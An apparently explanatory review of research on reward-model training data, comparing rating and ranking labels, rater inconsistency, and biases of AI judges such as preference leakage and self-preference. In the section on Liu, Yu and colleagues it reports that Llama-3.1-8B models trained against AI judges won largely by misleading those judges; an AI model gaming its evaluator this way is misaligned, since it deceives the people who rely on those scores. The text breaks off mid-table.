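Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final result. For 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the group's verdicts more permissive, rather than only adding noise.

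This may be partly a side effect of how they measured inconsistency. A person who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely produce a 15-point difference, so they look consistent and strict. Someone who uses the whole scale has many more chances to look inconsistent, and removing them raises the average even if their judgement is better.

Removing raters at random would also change some close majorities, so part of the 18.6% may be unrelated to the raters' inconsistency. The figure still shows that the choice of raters can matter a lot, but we can't tell from it whether the verdicts improved. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

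Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that errors should average out over many judgements. They reply, correctly, that this works only for errors that have no consistent direction, but their main evidence for a direction is the difference in harm scores, which the scale may partly explain. Another objection is that better statistical models could handle unreliable raters. They accept that such models exist, but argue that the models would treat having no opinion and having an opinion that depends on the wording as two versions of the same problem.

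Carelessness may explain some of the inconsistent scores, but it is less likely to explain all of them. According to the researchers, people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items still gave inconsistent scores. The researchers do blame carelessness for one of the PRISM cases, in which a person gave a 47 and then a 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt.

They also agree that an unstable preference can be useful. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Training on it becomes a problem when the other 25% depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first. They suggest repeating only a small share of questions to limit the cost.

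All of this evidence concerns scores, so it can't show why ratings conflict with rankings. But if a person's scores for the same answer can differ by 35 points, some of those scores will conflict with a ranking even if the format has no effect.

### Preferences of AI judges

Ghafouri and colleagues mention AI judges only in passing, as one of several methods based on the assumption that human judgements measure something stable. None of these studies examines whether an AI judge has preferences in the way a person might.

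An AI judge can be said to prefer an answer if it keeps picking that answer when the question is repeated or reworded, or when the answers are shown in the other order. In this limited sense, it can have a preference before it compares the answers. For example, it may give two answers equal scores even though the probabilities behind those scores already favour one of them.

### Teaching people what to prefer

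If people partly form their preferences while answering, developers can influence the result through the instructions, training or screen they give raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether developers can do this deliberately to make raters' judgements fit a preference model, which is a mathematical assumption about how people decide which of two things is better. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training AI on human judgements, and it relies on such a model. Researchers usually look for a model that already fits how people judge.

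In the first of three experiments, the researchers showed participants the information they would need to apply the chosen model. This was only a proof of concept, because this method requires knowing in advance how much each outcome is worth, which is what developers want to learn from people. In the second, they trained participants to follow a particular model, and in the third, they changed only the wording of the question. All three methods brought people's answers closer to the chosen model, though the new wording had a statistically significant effect only for some models in some settings.

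The tasks involved sequences of decisions, where the developer's choice of preference model matters a great deal. Judging a chatbot answer is usually treated as a single decision, for which the models differ much less, so the effects may be smaller there. But the experiments show that developers can make people's answers fit an assumed model better without learning anything new about what those people wanted beforehand.

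Clearer instructions can have a similar effect, as they did on the students in Nakamura and colleagues' study. Higher agreement is an improvement in a coding task like theirs, because the researchers decide what counts as moral rhetoric. When raters are asked which of two answers they prefer, higher agreement could mean that they understand the question better, or that they have learned to give the developer's answer instead of their own.

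## When the test uses the same format as the training

If raters favour different qualities when they compare answers than when they score them, a model trained on their rankings should learn to give answers that rank well. It would then look better in a test based on rankings than in one based on ratings. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by training one system on rankings and another on ratings, then testing both systems in both formats.

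### Training the two reward models

The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's 24,600 ratings of Alpaca-7B's answers and another on its 46,500 rankings of them. These judgements came from the experiment that produced the 58% conflict rate. The researchers had too few human judgements to train on, so they used people only to judge the finished systems.

Both reward models started as copies of Alpaca-7B, adapted to score an answer instead of writing one. The first learned to predict GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings by minimising this loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are:

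$$\mathcal{L}_A = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma(f_\theta(x, y)) - a'\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $f_\theta(x, y)$ is the reward model's raw score for that answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, $\theta$. The symbol $a'$ is the rating, rescaled from 1–7 to 0–1. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps the raw score to a number between 0 and 1, which makes it comparable with the rating. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all rated answers.

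For example, a rating of 6 becomes about 0.83. If the reward model's raw score is 1, then $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the error is 0.10 and the loss is 0.01. A raw score of 1.6 would bring the loss almost to zero.

The second reward model learned to predict which answer GPT-3.5-Turbo had chosen:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(g_\theta(x, y_a) - g_\theta(x, y_b)\right)\right]$$

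Here $y_a$ is the chosen answer, $y_b$ is the rejected one, $g_\theta$ is the second reward model's raw score, and the average covers all pairs with a winner. Applying $\sigma$ to the difference between the scores gives the probability that $y_a$ wins, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

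Matching the loss to the labels in this way is common. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) does the same with ratings and comparisons of simulated agents' behaviour.

The ranking loss needs a winner in each pair, so Bansal and colleagues dropped the ties, which made up about 47% of the rankings. That left roughly 25,000 pairs, about as many as there were ratings. Researchers can also train on ties. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), one earlier project treated a tie as half a win for each answer, which moves the two scores closer together during training.

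Adding 10 to the scores of both answers would change the rating loss but not the ranking loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study when this matters. If a judge gives high ratings to every answer to an easy prompt, a model trained on the ratings has to learn which prompts are easy, although this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. A loss based on differences avoids this problem, but it can be less precise when the data contain few informative pairs.

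Neither type of loss was always better in their analysis. They also ran an experiment in which existing reward models scored many answers to each prompt, and they trained with both losses on those scores. The difference-based loss led to clearly better choices for all three reward models when each prompt had at least 64 scored answers. Bansal and colleagues had only five, so it is hard to say which of their reward models had the better loss. In any case, a loss that is better overall should help a system in both tests, so it can't easily explain why the system does better in one format than in the other.

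### Choosing the best of 64 answers

The researchers then used each reward model for best-of-n, with 64 answers from Alpaca-7B to every test prompt. The rating-trained system returned the answer $y^*$ with the highest score:

$$y^* = \underset{y_1, \ldots, y_{64}}{\arg\max}\; f_\theta(x, y_j)$$

The ranking-trained system works the same way but uses $g_\theta$. Both systems rely on the same language model, so they differ only in which answers they choose. For the base model's results, the researchers picked one of the 64 answers at random.

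The test used 553 new prompts from four public collections and compared each system's answers with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. In the ranking test, raters saw the two answers side by side and chose one or called a tie. In the rating test, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, and the answer with the higher score won. Crowd workers and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged the answers in both formats, and each human judgement came from one worker.

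### The human results

Both systems beat the base model when people ranked the answers, and the ranking-trained system improved about twice as much as the other. The two improved by almost the same amount when people rated the answers instead.

| System | Win rate, human rankings | Gain over base, human rankings | Gain over base, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.9% | – | – |
| Rating-trained | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
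| Ranking-trained | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The ranking-trained system led by 5.9 points when evaluated with rankings, or about 33 extra wins in 553 prompts, while the rating-trained system led by 0.7 points when evaluated with ratings, or about four extra wins.

Adding each system's lead under its own format gives the crossed effect:

$$5.9 + 0.7 = 6.6 \text{ points}$$

If one system were better by the same margin in both tests, the two leads would cancel out and the crossed effect would be zero. A positive effect means the systems did relatively better in the format they were trained on.

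Nearly all of the 6.6 points come from the ranking test. The paper's main text says that each format favours the system trained on it, but the human results support this only for rankings. Bansal and colleagues are more careful in the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2024, where they say that people preferred the ranking-trained system under rankings but not under ratings.

The choice of test could still change a developer's decision. A developer who saw only the human rankings would conclude that training on rankings works about twice as well, while one who saw only the human ratings might choose whichever labels were cheaper to collect.

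### Why a matching test can help

Imagine Alpaca-7B writes two answers to a prompt. Answer P is accurate but dull, and answer Q is livelier but less accurate. Suppose raters weight accuracy at 0.7 and liveliness at 0.3 when they score single answers, but at 0.4 and 0.6 when they compare answers. DaVinci-003's answer is equally good on both qualities.

| Answer | Accuracy | Liveliness | Value with rating weights | Value with ranking weights |
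|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Q | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| DaVinci-003's answer | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A reward model trained on ratings learns the first set of weights and picks P, while one trained on rankings learns the second set and picks Q. P beats DaVinci-003's answer in the rating test but loses to it in the ranking test, and Q does the opposite. Each model's pick wins only in the test that uses the weights the model learned, even though the answers are the same in both tests.

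All the numbers are invented, and the weights could equally be the other way round. The effect only requires the weights to differ enough between formats to change the choice. P is better than Q whenever the weight on accuracy is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If raters gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 in ratings and 0.6 in rankings, both systems would pick P and the format of the test wouldn't matter for this prompt.

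Both systems can still improve on the base model in both tests, as they did in the experiment, because many answers are good or bad on either set of weights. Suppose accuracy and liveliness vary independently between answers, by equal amounts and along a bell curve. Choosing the best of 64 with one set of weights then gives, on average, this share of the improvement that the other set would give in its own test:

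$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \times \sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.84$$

So even these quite different weights would cost a system only about a sixth of its improvement when the test doesn't match its training.

A similar problem could arise if raters respond to something that shouldn't count, such as assertiveness. Tripathi and colleagues found that when the losing answer was made more assertive, AI judges often changed their choice but seldom changed which answer they scored higher. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to prefer assertive answers, and a ranking test could then reward the trained system for giving them. Tripathi and colleagues warn that these biases can mislead training, though their experiments tested judges and didn't train systems on the two formats.

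Because the training labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and not from people, the explanation can account for an advantage in human rankings only if comparing answers changes people's priorities in a similar way to GPT-3.5-Turbo's. This is plausible, since seeing two answers at once may draw attention to the same differences. But the experiment measured only which system won, so it can't show which qualities were responsible.

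### Results on different kinds of prompts

Bansal and colleagues also reported results separately for three of the four prompt collections. The table shows each system's win rate against DaVinci-003, and the last column adds the two leads, as before.

| Prompts | Ranking test: rating-trained | Ranking test: ranking-trained | Rating test: rating-trained | Rating test: ranking-trained | Crossed effect |
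|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant (188) | 46.7% | 52.6% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 9.4 points |
| Vicuna (80) | 48.6% | 54.3% | 44.3% | 38.1% | 11.9 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness prompts (129) | 45.1% | 48.8% | 47.0% | 46.8% | 3.9 points |

The system trained in the same format as the test led in all six comparisons, although its lead was only 0.2 points when the judge rated answers to the helpfulness prompts. On the Open Assistant and Vicuna prompts, the rating-trained system had a real lead under ratings, which it did not have in the overall human results.

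The paper doesn't say who judged these answers, but it was probably GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the judges were people, the win rates on the missing collection, Koala, would have to be about 20% and 28% in the ranking test to produce the overall human results, far below the 45–54% on the other three. Koala's 156 prompts make up more than a quarter of the test, so the results for these three collections may overstate or understate the effect on the full set.

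### Changing the training method

The researchers changed how they trained the systems in three further checks. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the fine-tuned and RoBERTa systems. It apparently also judged the systems in the last check, which reuses one of the RoBERTa results.

| Check | Ranking test: rating-trained | Ranking test: ranking-trained | Rating test: rating-trained | Rating test: ranking-trained | Crossed effect |
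|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | 42.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 43.0% | 2.3 points |
| RoBERTa reward models | 43.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 42.0% | 9.1 points |
| Ratings converted to rankings | 45.0% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 6.3 points |

Best-of-64 leaves the language model unchanged, so the researchers checked whether the effect persists when training changes the model. They had Alpaca-7B generate 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, used each reward model to select the best ones, and trained a separate copy of the language model on each set of selected answers. The copies then answered the test prompts once, with no reward model involved. The crossed effect fell to 2.3 points, perhaps because the copies only partly learned to imitate the selected answers.

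For the next check, the researchers replaced the reward models with versions of RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model of a different type, and went back to best-of-64. This produced the largest crossed effect of the three, 9.1 points. The rating-trained system led by 5.7 points under ratings, more than the ranking-trained system's 3.4-point lead under rankings. The imbalance in the human results therefore does not appear in every version of the experiment.

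In the main experiment, the reward models learned from different labels and used different losses, so either could have caused the crossed effect. In the most informative check, the researchers converted GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings into rankings, dropped the ties, and trained another RoBERTa model on these rankings with the ranking loss. Both systems then used the same loss, and the labels differed only in whether they came from scores or from direct choices.

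The crossed effect was still 6.3 points. This was 2.8 points smaller than with the rating loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That most of the effect remained suggests that the labels themselves caused most of it. The conversion also discarded the 57.4% of pairs with equal ratings, yet the system trained on the remaining pairs led by 4 points in the rating test.

The last two checks aren't independent, though, because both use the same results for the same ranking-trained system, 47.3% and 42.0%. If that system happened to do unusually well in the ranking test or unusually badly in the rating test, the crossed effect would be too large in both checks.

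### How much could be luck

Different test prompts would have produced slightly different win rates. With 553 prompts, the standard error of a win rate, which is the typical size of this random variation, is at most:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{553}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

A lead is the difference between two win rates. If their errors were independent, the lead would have a standard error of up to 3.0 points and a 95% margin of error of up to 5.9 points. The ranking-trained system's lead in the human ranking test is also 5.9 points, so its statistical significance is borderline. The rating-trained system's lead of 0.7 points is far too small to show a real difference on its own.

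The crossed effect combines four win rates, so its standard error could be up to about 4.2 points and its margin of error up to 8.3. The human result of 6.6 points and the fine-tuning and conversion results could therefore be luck. Only the RoBERTa result of 9.1 points is clearly larger than the margin.

This calculation is deliberately cautious, and the true margins are probably smaller. Ties reduce random variation because they count as half a win. The systems also answered the same prompts and faced the same opponent, so an unusually hard set of prompts would lower both win rates and have little effect on the difference between them. Calculating the true margins would require the individual judgements.

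Under the cautious assumptions, a new experiment would need about 1,800 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a crossed effect of 6.6 points. It could use fewer if the errors were strongly related.

The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single result. The human test, the three prompt collections and the three training checks all have positive crossed effects, and the system trained in the same format as the test leads in all 14 comparisons. If the test format made no difference, the same system should usually lead in both tests.

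But the 14 results are not from separate experiments, because they all come from just five reward models trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements of the same Alpaca answers. The fine-tuned systems learned from answers chosen by two of these reward models, and the results for the separate prompt collections use the same two. An oddity in the training data could therefore affect every result. The researchers trained each main reward model with three random seeds, which should reduce the influence of one lucky run, but they used the same labels each time.

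### Ties in the rating test

Ratings produce many ties, and ties make systems look more alike. Suppose one system wins 50% of its comparisons and another wins 40%, with no ties. If 40% of each system's comparisons become ties at random, and a tie counts as half a win, the first system's win rate stays at 50% and the second's rises to 44%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.

In the fine-tuning check, the base model's win rate against DaVinci-003 was 36.9% in the ranking test and 41.9% in the rating test. Both tests used the same model, so the difference may come from more ties in the rating test, which would have moved the win rate closer to 50%.

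Newer judges can have the same problem. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two AI judges assessed descriptions of simulated landings. The stronger judge gave many descriptions the lowest or highest score, so its scores tied on half of the pairs. When it ranked the descriptions directly, it tied them only 2.7% of the time.

The 0.7-point lead in the human rating test might therefore have been larger with a finer scale. But ties are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.7 and 5.9 points. If 40% of the rating comparisons were random ties, the lead without them would be about 1.2 points. Ties would have to occur on 88% of prompts to reduce a lead from 5.9 to 0.7 points.

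Random ties should also shrink both systems' gains by the same proportion. In the human results, the rating-trained system's gain over the base model fell from 5.3 points under rankings to 5.0 under ratings, a drop of 6%. The ranking-trained system's gain fell from 11.2 to 4.3 points, a drop of 62%. Random ties alone wouldn't produce such different drops, although sampling error could account for some of the difference.

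### A better system or a better match

A simpler explanation for the human results is that the ranking-trained system may be better, and ratings may be too coarse to show it. Its training data could well have been better, because the researchers kept a ranking only if GPT-3.5-Turbo made the same choice with the responses in both orders, and they had no such filter for the ratings.

Suppose the ranking-trained system is 5.9 points better and the rating test cuts every lead in half. The system should then lead by about 3 points under ratings. In the experiment it trailed by 0.7, which is 3.7 points below that prediction. With a standard error of up to 3 points, a gap this large could easily happen by chance, so the human results alone can't rule out this explanation.

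The checks are harder to explain by the coarseness of a test, which can hide a system's lead but shouldn't give a real lead to the other system. In the RoBERTa check, the rating-trained system was 5.7 points ahead under ratings and 3.4 points behind under rankings. It also led clearly under ratings on the Open Assistant and Vicuna prompts. These reversals are the best evidence that each format favours the system trained on it, but they probably all depend on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also provided the training labels.

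GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating and ranking prompts differed in their instructions as well as their format, so if the researchers reused them in the test, each system had the advantage of both familiar wording and a familiar format. This objection applies less to the human results, because people read guidelines with similar content but did not receive GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompts.

The size of the effect may also be specific to these models. A stronger judge with a finer scale might give ratings and rankings that agree more often, which would make the two reward models more alike. All of the experiments came from one laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles.

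### Experiments with newer models

A limited search found no replication with models from 2025 or 2026. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey posted in August 2026 before peer review, says the relationships between types of feedback, training methods and tests are "often unclear".

Some newer studies include part of this design. *GOPO* (2026), for example, compares a training method that uses the rank order of rewards with one that uses their values, and tests the results with both reward-model scores and GPT-5's direct choices. But both methods learn from the same reward model, so the study doesn't compare labels that judges gave in different formats.

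In the closest study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to train smaller AI judges. Some judges learned to score single answers from 0 to 9, and others to choose the better of two. They then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to do well with these judges. When the judge compared pairs, the copy wrote several answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was the share of the others it beat.

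The researchers tested the model from each kind of training on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Llama-3.1-8B trained on | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Choices | 90.8% | 86.2% |

A difference in judge size may explain some or all of the large gap on the hard prompts in favour of the model whose training matched the test. The judge that compared answers had 8 billion parameters, while the one that scored them had 4 billion. The main results also don't include a test in which a judge scores the choice-trained model's answers one at a time. Without it, nobody can calculate a crossed effect or tell whether the choice-trained model would have won in both formats.

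Both models also got their high win rates largely by misleading the judge, so the results are weak evidence of which one gives better answers. The score-trained model's methods worked almost as well in GPT-4.1's comparisons of creative writing, even though it had learned them from a judge that saw one answer at a time. But some of the choice-trained model's methods could make the competing answer look worse, which would not help in a test that shows each answer alone.

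## When the test uses the same AI judge as the training

Both systems in Bansal and colleagues' experiment learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was also one of the judges in the test. This is a second way for a test to match the training. If an AI judge consistently rewards things that people don't care about, a model trained on its judgements can learn to supply them, and will then score better with that judge than with people.

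The model may still improve by both standards, but more by the AI judge's than by people's. Suppose the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6 and both follow a bell curve. Picking the best of 64 answers by the judge's scores would raise the judge's score by about 2.3 standard deviations, but people's by only 0.6 × 2.3, or about 1.4.

An AI judge can favour a model for at least three reasons. The model may have learned the judge's preferences from its verdicts. The judge may favour its own writing, or writing that imitates it. Or the judge and the model may have been trained on much of the same data, so the model's text is familiar to the judge even though neither trained the other. These reasons often occur together, so they are hard to separate.

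### Judges and their students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI judges favour models trained on the judges' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions with no chat training, because such training might already have included text from other AI models.

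The three large models then compared the students' answers on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured their own Mistral student. GPT-4o's student beat Gemini's on 55.1% of prompts when GPT-4o was the judge, but on only 36.8% when Gemini was.

The preference leakage score compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both judges. GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95% and Gemini's 54.05%, so the score is:

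$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1 - 45.95}{45.95} + \frac{63.2 - 54.05}{54.05}\right) \approx 18.4\%$$

When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the number of points by which the win rate changes when the judge changes (18.3 here). These are the averages over both benchmarks:

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
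| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini, but the score alone can't show which judge is biased. One student's win is the other's loss, so both halves of the formula depend on the same gap between the two judges. A neutral GPT-4o and a strongly biased Gemini could produce the same score as two moderately biased judges. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with these human raters, Gemini favoured its own students most, and Llama favoured its own least.

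Students trained on a teacher's answers learn to write like the teacher. To test what happens when a student learns only from the teacher's choices, the researchers first trained a model on human-written answers. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between pairs of answers, and trained one copy of the model on each set of choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students were trained on the teachers' answers.

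A student can pick up a judge's preferences from its choices, but this seems to cause much less leakage than imitating its writing. The 5.2% is uncertain, since the selection of test prompts alone gives it a margin of error of about 4 points. Training on choices may also have changed the model less overall, which would leave less for the judge to favour.

A related judge can favour the student too. When GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%, which is within the margin of error. Leakage also grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no clear safe level.

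The judges don't seem to recognise their students' answers, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier trained for the task matched answers to the right student 82.4% of the time, so each student's writing had distinctive features. The judges may have responded to those features without identifying the source.

Li and colleagues tried to find these features by having another model rewrite the answers. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, removing the style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing only the wording cut it to 11.2%. The similar drops suggest that part of each came from having a third model rewrite the answers, whatever it was supposed to change.

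### Judges and their own answers

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which.

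On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. This gap slightly overstates how far a judge promotes its own answer, because the other judges push that answer down when they promote theirs. If each judge moves its own answer up by $b$ places, it moves the other seven down by an average of $b/7$. The measured gap is then $b + b/7$, so $b$ is about 1.07.

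GPT-5.6 Sol had by far the largest gap, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges put them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but its gap was only 0.97 because the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the average gap, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the 200 questions used for this test.

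The judges also scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and the scores sometimes did not match the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower. It may score all answers strictly, which would lower its scores without changing its ranks.

Comparing judges on the same answer rules out differences in answer quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. For example, a model that ranks thorough answers highly will probably also write them, so it can rank its own answers highly without giving them special treatment. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the doctors' review, so their results don't show whose rankings doctors would support.

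Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgement. A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one and so choose its own mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the measured self-preference remained after the swap, even though the judge no longer had an answer of its own to favour.

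The remaining 10.4% was unevenly spread. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% probability of being the better answer, and other models' wrong answers about the same. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% and other models' only about 42%. The 70B result comes from only 58 questions, but larger models tended to show more real self-preference.

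Poor judgement could also explain some of the smaller gaps in the medical study. Random errors move weak answers towards the middle of a ranking, so a poor judge whose own answers are weak would seem to favour them. This fits the two Qwen models, whose answers usually ranked near the bottom, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges already ranked near the middle.

### Judging without any writing

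In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-preference remains when there is no writing style to favour. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as a setting or an event. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

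GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others. But most judges also gave high scores to the best selectors, so the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They also excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. The average self-preference among the remaining eight was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. With all ten judges, it was 0.18 points, though the effect was not significant in a further analysis that let self-preference vary between judges.

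A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection with 50.7% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance, so the judges had recognisable habits of choosing. But they didn't favour selections that fitted those habits. This suggests that writing style matters more than a general preference for whatever the judge would have chosen, although choosing story elements is quite different from answering a prompt.

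Labels had a clearer effect. Judges gave selections labelled "your own selection" about 4.9 points on average and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. This seems to conflict with the medical study, where naming the models slightly reduced self-preference. The difference may arise because judges don't connect a name like "gpt-5.6-sol" with themselves.

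### Familiar text

Models from the same family usually share much of their training data, so family preferences offer some evidence about the third cause. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. No judge saw its own answers.

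The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with an average of 54.4% from the other judges, so its family preference was 7.6 points. It supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, but part of that gap arose because Qwen's answers were the best. The Yi judge's family preference was also 7.6 points, although it had seemed impartial because Yi's answers were weak. The preference averaged 6.7 points across all four families, and it didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for which answer people preferred, on the subset where they had human verdicts.

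Judges were also better at predicting text from their own model family. They gave a typical token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

This result fits the idea that judges prefer familiar text, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because predictable text could have other features that the judge favours. Model families also share training methods and designs, so the result can't be attributed to shared data alone. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) provides more direct evidence about data. It compared judges' verdicts with those of outside AI judges and found that the data used in a judge's later training affects its self-preference.

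The four judges were also poor at the task. On pairs where two people agreed, the judges matched them only 57.1% of the time, and changing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The family preference may be stronger or weaker in newer models.

### AI rankings beside human ones

Researchers have used AI judges to help train models since well before anyone carefully measured these biases. In 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues released AlpacaFarm, a framework that simulates human feedback to test methods that learn from it. Bansal and colleagues cite it as evidence that an AI model's choices can improve another model, but that doesn't establish whether an AI judge measures the improvement fairly.

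AI judges and human raters often rank models in nearly the same order. Li and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.967 between Arena-Hard's rankings and those from people's votes on hard prompts at LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. But an AI judge can still favour particular models even when the correlation is this high.

AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, used a preview version of GPT-4 as its judge. The judge ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on answers from the GPT series, an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena's voters did, and ranked itself one place higher. These differences are what we would expect if the judge favoured models similar to itself, but four models are far too few to show a general pattern.

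Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on individual pairs of answers. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it erred towards the related model more often than away from it, by 17.8 percentage points. The paper's main text describes the related model as a student of GPT-4, but its appendix describes pairs in which GPT-4's own answer competed with a student's. The 17.8-point difference could therefore reflect either preference leakage or ordinary self-preference.

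A better test would be to train one model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same answers, then have both people and the AI judge compare the two models. If people and the AI judge each favoured the model trained on their own kind of labels, that would be a crossed effect like the one for formats. None of these studies did this, and Bansal and colleagues trained only on AI labels.

### Readers' votes

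Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, report a gap between "AI preference" and real user engagement. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and divided the answers to each question into four levels by number of votes. They then asked AI models to write answers aimed at each level. "AI preference" here means how a model changes its answer when asked for one that will get more engagement, so neither this term nor "user engagement" refers to a rater's choice between answers.

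The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, the more popular ones tended to have more emotional appeal and memorable expression, and slightly less explicit reasoning. A rule for predicting popularity from the AI-written answers did not work on real ones, where its correlation with actual popularity was between −0.04 and −0.10 for the four model families.

Votes also depend on things like who saw the answer and when, so the researchers compared only answers to the same question and don't treat votes as a direct measure of preference. In a separate test, they rewrote the overexplained parts of AI answers and asked people to compare the results with real answers of similar popularity. People preferred the rewritten answers 67.4% of the time.

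The study is therefore weak evidence about how often human and AI raters disagree, but it does suggest a preference that training could pass on to other models. If AI judges reward the explicit reasoning that these models add to make an answer popular, a model trained on the judges' labels may learn to explain more than readers want.

### GPT-3.5-Turbo as teacher and judge

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers from Alpaca-7B and DaVinci-003, never its own. It might still have favoured either side, since DaVinci-003 also came from OpenAI and Li and colleagues list Alpaca among the models trained on the GPT series' answers. But any such bias would apply equally to both systems, so it should have had little effect on the gap between them.

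Learned preferences are a bigger concern, because both reward models picked answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo was likely to prefer. This could have inflated the systems' measured improvement over the base model when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. The RoBERTa check allows a rough comparison with the human results, using the base model's win rates from the fine-tuning check. The table shows each system's gain over the base model in percentage points.

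| System and test | People, main experiment | GPT-3.5-Turbo, RoBERTa check |
|---|---|---|
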